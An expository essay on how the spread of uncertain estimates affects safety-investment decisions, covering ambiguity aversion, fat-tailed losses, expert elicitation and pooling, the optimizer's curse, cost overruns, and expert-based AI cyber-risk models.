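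Baron rejects ambiguity aversion as a standard of rational choice, partly because of the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an event that leads to the same outcome whichever option a person chooses shouldn't affect the choice. In Ellsberg's bets, a yellow ball loses with both X and Y and wins with both V and W. If yellow is ignored, each pair is a choice between red and blue, so someone who prefers X should also prefer V.

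Baron also argues that ambiguity is a feeling that information is missing, and that this feeling can change even when the situation doesn't. Most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. But the first urn can also seem ambiguous, because the person will draw from the top layer and nobody knows how many red balls are in it. For the second urn, a coin toss after the draw could decide whether the person's guess or the opposite colour wins, which would make the chance of winning 50% whatever the mixture.

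The coin toss works because a bet on red wins exactly when a bet on black loses. A company has no opposite bet to combine with a safeguard, so it can't remove its ambiguity this way. The point about the top layer applies better to companies. A company may feel that it knows its incident probability because 150 of 10,000 comparable plants had incidents, but become less sure when asked how comparable its own plant is.

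Maxmin can also be expensive for a buyer who faces many decisions. Suppose a company considers a hundred unrelated safeguards, each with an effectiveness between 20% and 100% against an incident probability of 3%. If it refuses them all, it gives up an average saving of 0.6 million on each, or 60 million in total, even though it is very unlikely that most of them would work badly. Someone also has to decide where the range ends, because a range that excludes only the impossible would run from 0% to 100% for nearly any hazard.

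Baron instead treats a probability as a personal degree of belief and measures it by comparing bets. An engineer who is indifferent between betting on an incident and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn with 2% red balls assigns the incident a probability of 2%, even if the event is unique. This gives a buyer a usable number in most cases, and the hundred safeguards are a good reason to use it. The objection to invented weights remains serious when one decision matters far more than all the others and the engineer's answer changes every time someone asks.

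### Limits that an owner must meet with stated confidence

When a regulator requires an owner to show with a stated level of confidence that the incident probability is below a limit, the spread of the probability estimate matters because the owner has to compare a high percentile of that estimate with the limit. The table assumes a limit of 2%, a required confidence of 95%, and a lognormal estimate with its mean fixed at 1%.

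| σ | 95th percentile of *p* | Confidence that *p* is below 2% | Does the plant comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.6% | 99% | Yes |
| 0.6 | 2.2% | 93% | No |
| 1.0 | 3.1% | 88% | No |

The safeguard loses 0.6 million on average in every row. In the bottom two rows, the owner must still act, and the safeguard would bring the plant within the limit. At a σ of 1.0, for example, it lowers the 95th percentile to about 1.3%.

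A study might be a cheaper way to comply. At a σ of 1.0, learning *p* exactly is worth about 0.11 million to a buyer who minimizes expected cost. It is worth about 0.71 million to an owner who would otherwise have to buy the safeguard, because the study would have an 88% chance of showing that the plant already complies.

A wider spread doesn't always make compliance harder, because the test depends on how likely *p* is to exceed the limit, not on how far it exceeds it. Suppose one plant has a 90% chance of an incident probability of 0.9% and a 10% chance of 2.1%, while another has a 96% chance of 0.2% and a 4% chance of 20%. Both means are about 1%. The first plant fails the test and the second passes, although the second plant's worst case is almost ten times as high.

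The result also depends on which uncertainties the analyst includes. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) says that most environmental decisions involve uncertainty about models and parameters as well as variation between people and places. An analyst who leaves out uncertainty about the model can report higher confidence for the same plant.

In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Terje Aven opposes fixed limits on acceptable risk. He imagines a government choosing whether to limit the annual probability of a serious oil spill to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. He expects it to choose the weaker limit, because the stricter one might rule out the best overall solution. Most installations would then comply easily, and companies would pay for risk assessments with obvious conclusions. He adds that estimates are too imprecise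 for such limits when uncertainty is large, and that limits encourage companies to do no more than meet them.

He prefers the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company must adopt a safety measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, the break-even incident probability for the safeguard falls from 2% to 0.67%, so an owner whose mean estimate is 1.5% buys it. With a fixed multiple, the decision still depends only on the mean. The spread matters only if the owner accepts a higher multiple when less is known.

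### Aven's objection to expected values

Aven accepts that an expected value can be a good prediction when it covers many similar cases. About 250 people died on Norway's roads in the year before he wrote, and he would expect a similar number the next year. But for terrorism, the expected number of deaths could be 0.01 even though an attack might kill millions. A manager who sees only the 0.01 would not know that so many people could die. Aven concludes that cost-benefit analyses based on expected net present value largely ignore uncertainty.

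He also objects to the probabilities themselves. On one offshore installation, maintenance staff put the probability of a leak at 10%, using historical data and assuming that a new maintenance programme would work. The 10% didn't reflect the operations managers' concerns about corrosion and other effects of changing conditions. In another example, an analyst in the 1970s estimates that a North Sea diver has a 1% chance of health problems over the next 30 years. The estimate fits what people knew at the time, but many divers later became seriously ill.

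Aven therefore wants companies to give weight to caution itself, for example by using robust designs and extra barriers. Norwegian rules require fireproof panels on living quarters that face the process and drilling areas of an offshore installation. He thinks experience of fires justifies the rule, whatever fire probability an analyst calculates for a particular installation. He treats the precautionary principle as a special case of caution that applies when the consequences are scientifically uncertain. Some AI developers apply this principle to models whose dangers they can't rule out.

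Aven and Flage (2009), in *Use of decision criteria based on expected values to support decision-making*, reject most proposed adjustments to expected net present value and to the expected cost per life saved, because they "add more confusion than value". They argue that managers will always have to use judgement beyond the analysis. *Contributions to risk management*, a University of Stavanger thesis, similarly accepts that expected values are rational under portfolio theory, in which the results of many projects tend to average out, but gives more weight to uncertainty and caution.

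Decision analysts can answer much of this. An expected cost doesn't have to predict what will happen, because the buyer uses it only to compare options. If a disaster is worse than its monetary cost, the buyer can account for that with a utility function. Aven considers the choice of function arbitrary and notes that some managers don't want to commit to one. But a manager who overrides the analysis also trades money against safety, and nobody else can check whether that trade-off is consistent with the manager's previous one.

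The leak estimate needs to be averaged in the same way as the estimate for the cracked weld. Suppose the probability of a leak is 10% if the maintenance programme works and 50% if it fails. If there is a one-in-four chance that it will fail, the mean probability is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%, or 20%. The managers' worry can then change the decision by raising the mean, without any special allowance for uncertainty.

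The divers are a harder case, because averaging over explanations helps only if someone thinks of the right one. Aven (2010), in *On the Need for Restricting the Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessments*, reports that analysts accept probability for ordinary random variation but disagree about the best way to describe a lack of knowledge. An analyst can reserve some probability for unknown harms, but has little evidence for how much. That is a good argument for designs that are easy to change, but a buyer can't use it to decide whether to pay 1.2 million or 12 million for a particular safeguard.

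### Expected losses without a limit

An expected-cost comparison doesn't work if the expected loss is infinite. Suppose an incident causes a loss of at least 10 million, and the chance that the loss exceeds any larger amount *x* is 10 million divided by *x*. A loss above 100 million then has a 10% chance, and a loss above 1 billion has a 1% chance. Losses between 10 and 100 million add about 23 million to the mean. Losses ten times larger are ten times less likely, so those between 100 million and 1 billion add another 23 million. Every further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

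An analyst can make the mean finite by counting every loss above some cap as equal to the cap. At an incident probability of 1.5%, the choice then depends on the cap:

| Largest loss counted | Mean loss per incident | Expected net saving from buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 56 million | −0.70 million |
| 100 billion | 102 million | −0.28 million |
| 10 trillion | 148 million | +0.13 million |

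The decision reverses at a cap of about 2.3 trillion. The chance that an incident exceeds that cap is about 1 in 227,000, and no company has data on events that rare.

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that a problem like this can arise from ordinary statistics. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much consumption people should give up today for one certain extra unit in the distant future, when climate change may have made everyone much poorer. The argument runs as follows:

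1. Set consumption today at 1, and let *Y* be the logarithm of future consumption after climate damage.
2. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. Its value compared with a unit today is *M* = *β* exp(−*ηY*), where *η* measures risk aversion and *β* is the weight given to the future. If *η* is 2 and consumption falls to 1% of today's level, an extra unit is worth 10,000 times as much as it would be at today's level.
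3. If *Y* follows a normal distribution with a known mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*, the average value is finite: *E*[*M*] = *β* exp(−*ημ* + ½*η*²*s*²). It rises with the spread but has a limit for any given *s*.
4. If nobody knows *s*, people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Averaging over the possible values of *s* turns the normal distribution into a Student-*t* distribution, which has a similar shape but fatter tails. With five degrees of freedom, a result more than four units below the centre has a chance of about 0.5%, compared with 0.003% under the normal distribution.
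5. In the lower tail of *Y*, the probability falls only as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Their product grows without limit, so *E*[*M*] is infinite.

Weitzman then makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. The minimum depends on a parameter *λ*, which measures how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If *λ* is 100, society would give up 1% of its consumption to avoid a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. With *η* at 2, this puts the minimum at about 1% of today's consumption. Raising *λ* to 1,000 lowers it to about 0.1%. The theorem is that *E*[*M*] grows without limit as *λ* rises, however many observations people have.

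Removing the infinity therefore doesn't solve the practical problem, because the answer still depends on a bound that nobody knows how to set. For a fixed *λ*, more data do eventually bring *E*[*M*] to its correct value. Weitzman also says the problem disappears when prior knowledge limits the total damage, as it does for a risk to only a small part of a person's or society's wealth.

For climate change, he starts from 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumes a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C. He calls these figures extremely crude and considers that part of the problem. He also suggests that the theorem may make a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary, because an ordinary risk-averse person already has strong reasons to fear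 an unknown spread when the possible damage has no clear limit.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts Weitzman's mathematics but thinks its assumptions are too strong. One is that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10²⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them is extremely expensive. Weitzman's minimum level of consumption avoids the absurd result but does not determine how much the society should spend.

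Nordhaus also disputes the estimates of warming. Weitzman averaged the 95th percentiles of the 22 studies, which is correct only if they all use the same data. An analyst should combine the distributions first and then find the percentile. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to estimate an upper limit of about 11°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and suggests cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. Weitzman had already considered such a limit, but he thinks it doesn't settle the matter because nobody knows how much damage such temperatures would do.

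Nordhaus estimates the tail of economic disasters directly from output data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods in the sample. He fits a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a disaster falls as a power of its size and a higher exponent means a thinner tail. The exponent is 4.2 for all disasters and about 2.4 for those in which output fell by more than 70%. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

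This evidence is less reassuring than he suggests. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density, but his estimates are for the cumulative distribution, whose exponent near zero consumption is one higher. With that correction, a risk aversion of 3 would be enough in his example. For the worst disasters the threshold is about 2.4, with a standard error of at least 0.75, and Weitzman's own value for risk aversion is 2. The countries in the sample could also trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible if the whole world economy collapsed.

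Nordhaus's point about policy is more useful to a buyer. The theorem leaves out policies, and a terrible outcome affects a choice only if one of the options makes it less likely or less severe. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much to spend on smaller ones. Suppose losses have no limit, but the safeguard prevents only incidents that would cost less than 1 billion. It saves about 0.41 million on average, whatever cap the analyst puts on losses, so the buyer should decline it at a price of 1.2 million.

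Nordhaus recommends testing a decision by including rarer and rarer events. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault might consider every earthquake with an annual probability of at least 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the best distance settles at 100 metres, the planner can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the decision depends on the tail. Nordhaus finds no proof that climate change is a case of this kind, but he wants analysts to keep looking. His other candidates include asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement". Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

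## Getting a mean from expert judgements

If an incident has never happened, a buyer usually has to get its mean probability by elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. Experts give a best guess and perhaps a range, but rarely a mean, and they often disagree. An analyst has to work out the mean from these answers, and the result can depend heavily on their spread.

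Morgan, in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers elicitation a valuable addition to other evidence, but distinguishes topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which no such experts exist. The methods below assume a topic of the first kind. The example is again the safeguard that costs 1.2 million, removes 60% of the incident probability and guards against a loss of 100 million, so it breaks even at an incident probability of 2%.

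### From a best guess and a range to a mean

Suppose an expert's best guess for the incident probability is 1%, with a low value of 0.25% and a high value of 4%. The range runs from a quarter of the best guess to four times it, so a lognormal distribution fits it well. The analyst finds the mean as follows:

1. Treat the best guess as the median, 1%.
2. Decide how much probability the range holds. If it holds 90%, each end is 1.645 standard deviations from the centre on the logarithmic scale, so σ = ln 4/1.645 = 0.84.
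3. Calculate the mean: 1% × exp(0.84²/2) = 1.4%.

The expert's three numbers aren't enough to determine the second step. If the range covers less than 90% of the probability, the same numbers give a larger σ and a higher mean.

| Probability inside the range 0.25% to 4% | σ | Mean | Expected net saving from buying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.84 | 1.4% | −0.34 million |
| 80% | 1.08 | 1.8% | −0.12 million |
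| 70% | 1.34 | 2.4% | +0.27 million |
| 60% | 1.65 | 3.9% | +1.13 million |

The decision changes when the range holds about 76% of the probability. If it holds 60%, a true 90% range would run from about 0.07% to 15%, and values above 15% would account for about half of the mean. Counting the impossible probabilities above 100% as 100% lowers that mean only to 3.7%.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) warn in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* that asking only for a "best guess" leaves it unclear whether the expert means the mode (the single most likely value), the median or the mean. For a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.84, a best guess of 1% implies a mean of 1% if the expert meant the mean, 1.4% if she meant the median, and 2.9% if she meant the mode. The buyer should accept the safeguard only if the expert meant the mode, so it is worth asking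 the expert which one she meant.

### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Researchers test experts' ranges by asking about quantities whose true values they know or will learn later. The hit rate is the share of ranges that contain the true value. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges have a hit rate of 90%, and an overconfident expert's have a lower one.

| Who gave the ranges | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
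| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in typical studies | 90% | 30% to 60% |
| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals, among others | 90% or 95% | 40% to 60% |
| Experts and novices forecasting exchange rates | 90% | 40% to 56% |
| Auditors estimating account balances, after detailed training | 98% | 93% |

These figures come from the review of earlier work in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). In the paper's first experiment, 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego gave 90% ranges for 20 questions about the industry and 20 about the university, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident, because the experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. In a second experiment, people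 wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

Cost estimators have the same problem. According to *Understatement of Risk and Uncertainty by Subject Matter Experts (SMEs)* (2011), experts who are asked for a minimum and a maximum without feedback give values near the 20th and 80th percentiles. That range holds 60% of the probability, as in the last row of the safeguard table. An analyst who took 0.25% and 4% as true limits and fitted a triangular distribution peaking at 1% would get a mean of 1.75% and decline the safeguard. But if the range holds only 60% of the probability, the mean is 3.9%.

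Better questions reduce experts' overconfidence. *How To Survey Confidence* describes a four-step procedure in which experts give a realistic low value, a high value and a best guess, and then say how confident they are that the range contains the truth. With this procedure, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but it may not be enough for this decision. If the range from 0.25% to 4% holds 80% of the probability, the mean is 1.8% and the buyer declines, but if it holds 68.1%, the mean is 2.6% and the buyer accepts.

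An analyst can also correct the answers afterwards. Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, use an expert's past answers to estimate how far to stretch each side of the range and how far to move the median. One expert had given 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of tracked objects put into orbit in each of 26 years. The true number fell outside the range 18 times, whereas a calibrated expert would have missed two or three times. For the following year, the correction changed the expert's percentiles from 572, 712 and 865 to 2, 335 and 1,490.

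The correction widened the range and also more than halved the median, because this expert's medians were typically about 2.5 times too high. Widening the range without lowering the median can therefore overstate the mean. If the safeguard's expert had the same bias, the median would fall from 1% to about 0.41% and the mean from 3.9% to 1.6%, which is below break-even again. For a new expert from the same field, Clemen and Lichtendahl estimate a smaller downward correction, to about 79% of the stated median, which would leave the mean at 3.1%.

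It is hard to know how much to widen a particular expert's range. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 expert 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, between experts and between questions. Jon Baron, quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical correction will work consistently, because the problem is psychological, but that changing how people answer might help a lot. The statistician Leonard Savage worried that an expert who suspects the analyst of adjusting her answers may start adjusting them herself in advance. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong reply to him, though they believe most experts would rather be calibrated.

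Nearly all this evidence concerns quantities that people can look up or measure, such as sales, exchange rates and account balances. Nobody can look up the true probability of a rare incident, so applying a 60% hit rate to it is an extrapolation. Still, 60% is a better starting point than 90%, which few of the tested groups came near.

### Pooling experts who disagree

Pooling means combining several experts' judgements into one probability or distribution. Suppose three experts put the incident probability at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and each has already averaged over her own uncertainty. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three probabilities divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product.

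| Pooling method | Incident probability | Expected net saving from buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | +1.02 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.03% | −0.58 million |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1.0% | −0.60 million |

The spread of the experts' estimates substantially affects only the arithmetic mean. If the three experts had said 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the geometric mean would still be 1%, but the arithmetic mean would be about 1.2% and the buyer would decline under every method.

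The argument for the arithmetic mean is the same as for the cracked weld. If one expert is right and the buyer can't tell which, each expert's figure might be what Howard calls the definitive number, so the buyer should use the mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends this method with an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.2%.

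People who use a geometric mean usually apply it to the odds, meaning the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *aggregating forecasts* explains why, using two forecasts of rain, 80% and 99%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities gives an 89% chance of rain and a 4.5% chance of no rain, which don't add up to 100%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, and their geometric mean corresponds to a 95.2% chance of rain. For small probabilities, the two methods give almost the same result.

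Pooling the odds also responds consistently to new evidence. Suppose the three experts learn something that doubles the odds of an incident. The result is 2.04% whether the analyst updates each expert's estimate before pooling or updates the pooled estimate. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 6.8% and pooling first gives 7.1%. Pooling the odds also suits experts who have each seen part of the evidence, since averaging the logarithms of the odds averages the strength of that evidence. The method has done well in large collections of forecasts, but that record is a weak guide to a rare incident. Among 100 comparable plants, we would expect about four incidents using the arithmetic mean and about one using the geometric mean, a difference that chance could easily hide.

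The better method therefore depends on why the experts disagree. If they have shared their evidence and still differ by a factor of 100, they probably believe in different models of the plant, which can't all be right. The arithmetic mean is then better. But 90% of the 3.7% mean comes from the expert who said 10%, so the buyer should question her most closely. If she lowers her estimate below 4.9%, the mean falls below 2%.

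### Pooling whole distributions

When each expert gives a distribution for a quantity, the mean of the averaged distribution equals the average of the experts' means. The same isn't true of medians, as Cooke and colleagues point out, so an analyst who averages best guesses leaves out each expert's own spread. If the figures of 0.1%, 1% and 10% were medians, and each expert's 90% range ran from a quarter of her median to four times it, every mean would be 1.43 times the median, and the pooled mean would be 5.3% instead of 3.7%.

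Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is worse than averaging their distributions. Cooke and colleagues describe one expert with a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another with a range from 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which neither expert considers likely, while averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that a statistical test rejected the calibration of the averaged percentiles at the 5% level in 18 of 33 expert studies.

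Keeping the distributions also improves single-number forecasts. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 forecasts, Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from taking the median of an equally weighted combination.

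### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's method, known as the Classical Model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions from their own field. The analyst scores each expert on two things and multiplies the scores:

- Statistical accuracy is the probability of results at least as far from the expert's stated percentages as those observed, if the expert were well calibrated. Having seven or more of ten true values outside one's 90% ranges, for example, has a probability of about 1 in 110,000.
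- Informativeness measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. An expert who gives a huge range for everything may be accurate, but scores low here.

Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The weights can easily determine whether the safeguard is worth buying. For example, the pooled mean is above 2% if the expert who said 10% gets more than about 15% of the total weight and the experts who said 0.1% and 1% split the rest equally.

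Colson and Cooke tested whether the weights help on new questions by calculating them from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scoring them on the rest. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The gain came from narrower distributions. Equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone, averaging 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights.

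Earlier results were mixed. Robert Clemen, for example, removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives tails a chance of 50%. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the second's weight, so the combined chance of tails is only 32% when the weights are tested on that tail.

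It is also unclear how much experts really differ. Lin and Wang's *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations* found that calibration varied less between experts than between questions, and concluded that screening experts with calibration questions may achieve little. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers randomly among the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed by more than chance could explain. Both findings can be true, since real differences between experts may be small compared with the variation due to which questions they are asked.

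Colson and Cooke chose an informativeness score that is insensitive to the tails of a distribution, so an expert with good central ranges could earn a high weight and still be badly wrong about the upper tail. This matters to a safety buyer because the upper tail often accounts for much of the mean probability of an incident. The evidence supports using performance weights for measurable quantities much more strongly than for the probability of something that has never happened.

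### The optimizer's curse

A buyer usually compares several safeguards and picks the one with the best estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen safeguard is likely to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an overestimated safeguard is more likely to be picked.

Suppose three safeguards each prevent an expected loss of 1.0 million and cost 1.2 million, so none is worth buying. A study estimates each benefit with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation 1 million. The highest of the three estimates averages 1.85 million and exceeds the cost about 81% of the time. A buyer who then chooses that safeguard has an expected loss of 0.2 million. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that the average overestimate rises from 0.85 standard deviations with three options to about two with 30.

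The overestimate is smaller when one option really is much better. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original paper fixed a simulation error that had made the overestimate look smaller than it was. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported, and the buyer picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

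Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, which describes what the buyer would expect before seeing the study. If the prior and the error are both normally distributed, the corrected mean is

corrected mean = *m* + [*s*²/(*s*² + *d*²)] × (*V* − *m*)

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *V* is the estimate, and *d* is the standard deviation of its error. The estimate gets less weight as *d* increases.

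Suppose safeguards of this kind prevent an expected loss of 0.5 million on average, with a standard deviation of 1 million, and a study estimates the benefit of this one at 2 million. That estimate corresponds to an incident probability of 3.3%, well above break-even.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Corrected benefit | Equivalent incident probability | Buy at 1.2 million? |
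| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 50% | 1.25 million | 2.1% | Yes |
| 2 million | 20% | 0.80 million | 1.3% | No |

The estimate is 2 million in both rows, but the larger error reverses the decision by lowering the mean benefit. When the study is noisier, the buyer has less reason to think that this safeguard is better than usual.

The correction can also raise an estimate. If such safeguards usually prevented 2 million in losses and a study with an error of 1 million estimated only 0.8 million, the corrected benefit would be 1.4 million and the buyer should accept.

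When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which option ranks first. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of how many it holds. One box has a reliable label of 50, and nine others have very noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so a buyer who knew how noisy the labels were would do better to take the box labelled 50.

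Other commenters ask where the prior should come from, which is the method's main weakness. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction removes the bias only if the prior is right. In the first row of the table, the buyer would decline if the prior mean were below 0.4 million instead of 0.5 million. A buyer who doubts the result has to defend a prior mean that low, and a general feeling that the estimate is too good to be true is not enough.

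Sometimes the prior can be estimated from the other options. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's approach as a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a common population. If the estimates for many comparable safeguards average 0.5 million with a standard deviation of 1.41 million, their variance is 2. Estimation error with a standard deviation of 1 million accounts for a variance of 1, which leaves a variance of 1 for the true benefits. This gives the prior in the example, with a mean of 0.5 million and a standard deviation of 1 million.

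Mudd and colleagues (2025) develop a related correction for companies that run many online experiments and use the same data to pick a change and to measure its effect. The bias from this double use of the data increases with sampling noise and shrinks as the true effect grows. Their method adjusts the correction for each experiment, which makes the results less sensitive to the choice of prior. Safety buyers have far fewer results, so their priors will usually depend more on judgement.

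### Prices that turn out too low

The price of a safeguard is also an expert estimate, and for large projects it tends to be too low. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost about 45% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. If the safeguard cost 20% more than estimated, its price would be 1.44 million and the break-even incident probability would rise from 2% to 2.4%. If it cost 45% more, break-even would be 2.9%.

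In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg attributes cost overruns to optimism bias, which is honest overconfidence, and to strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters understate costs to win approval. His remedy is reference-class forecasting, which the American Planning Association endorsed in 2005. The planner finds comparable finished projects and uses the distribution of their overruns to adjust the new estimate. Other researchers dispute how much these two causes explain, and measured overruns depend on which early estimate the analyst starts from. A buyer can use the method without settling the dispute about causes, as long as the past estimates date from the same stage of planning as the new one.

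*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* explains that planners choose this adjustment, called an uplift, from the distribution according to how much risk of a further overrun they will accept. That is sensible for setting a budget, but a buyer who minimizes expected cost needs the mean overrun. Suppose ten comparable safeguards had overruns of −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40%, 80% and 125%.

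| Uplift | Size | Price | Break-even incident probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1.20 million | 2.0% |
| Median overrun | 12.5% | 1.35 million | 2.25% |
| Mean overrun | 30% | 1.56 million | 2.6% |
| Enough for eight of the ten projects | 40% | 1.68 million | 2.8% |

A buyer who used the median overrun would wrongly accept the safeguard at a mean incident probability of 2.4%, and a buyer who used the cautious budget figure would wrongly decline it at 2.7%. The two worst projects account for about two-thirds of the mean overrun, so the result depends on whether they belong in the reference class. Adding more cases reduces this dependence. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a report for the UK Department for Transport, increased the number of cases in each class, but few organizations have such records for new kinds of safeguard.

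The optimizer's curse also applies to prices. If a buyer gets three estimates for the same work, each with an independent error of 0.2 million, the lowest will be about 0.17 million too low on average. A lowest estimate of 1.2 million therefore suggests a true price of 1.37 million and a break-even probability of 2.3%, unless the supplier must honour the estimate.

### Whether more doubt raises or lowers the mean

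Only means matter when cost is linear in independent inputs and the buyer can't learn more before choosing. This rule still holds when an expert gives a best guess and a range, but the expert hasn't supplied a mean, so the analyst has to infer it partly from the spread.

More doubt can raise or lower the inferred mean. If the expert's median stays at 1% but her range covers 60% of the probability instead of 90%, the mean rises from 1.4% to 3.9% and the expected benefit of the safeguard rises to 2.3 million. But if the buyer treats that 2.3 million as an estimate with an error of 2 million and uses the same prior, the corrected benefit is 0.87 million and the buyer should decline.

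Whether to make that second correction depends on what the expert has already considered. If her range already reflects how often comparable plants have had incidents, combining it with a prior based on the same plants counts that evidence twice. If she looked only at the details of this plant, leaving out the prior ignores evidence that the buyer has. The analyst needs to ask her what she considered, because her answer can change a decision with a 2% break-even.

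## Expert estimates in AI risk models

An AI developer considering a safeguard usually has few past incidents to count, so most of the inputs to its risk model come from experts. In some studies, experts gave a single probability, and in others they gave a best guess with a range. For several models of cyberattacks, a language model provided the estimates instead. Each of these choices can change the mean, so the developer needs to know how analysts obtained an estimate before asking how its spread affects the decision.

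### From a scenario to an annual loss

The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate a baseline, meaning the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, from historical data and case studies.
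4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to indicate how capable an AI system is.
5. Ask experts for the AI uplift, meaning the change in each factor when attackers have a system of a given capability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For a cyberattack, the factors multiply:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

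Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim 0.5 million. The baseline is 20 successes and 10 million of harm a year. If AI raises the attempts per group to 30 and the success rate to 3%, annual harm rises to 22.5 million, an uplift of 12.5 million.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). They make estimates alone, discuss their differences, and estimate again, and the analyst combines the second set. For each factor, they give a range, a best guess and their confidence in the range. *How To Survey Confidence* found that asking for estimates in this form reduced overconfidence but didn't remove it.

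Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode, not the mean. For quantities such as damage, they fit a distribution whose mean is

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6

Here *m* is the best guess, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. A computer chooses *a* and *b* to match the expert's range and confidence. If the best guess is 1 million and the possible values run from 0 to 10 million, the mean is 2.3 million. Raising the highest value to 16 million raises the mean to 3.3 million. The expected harm therefore rises when an expert becomes less sure of the upper end, even if her best guess stays the same.

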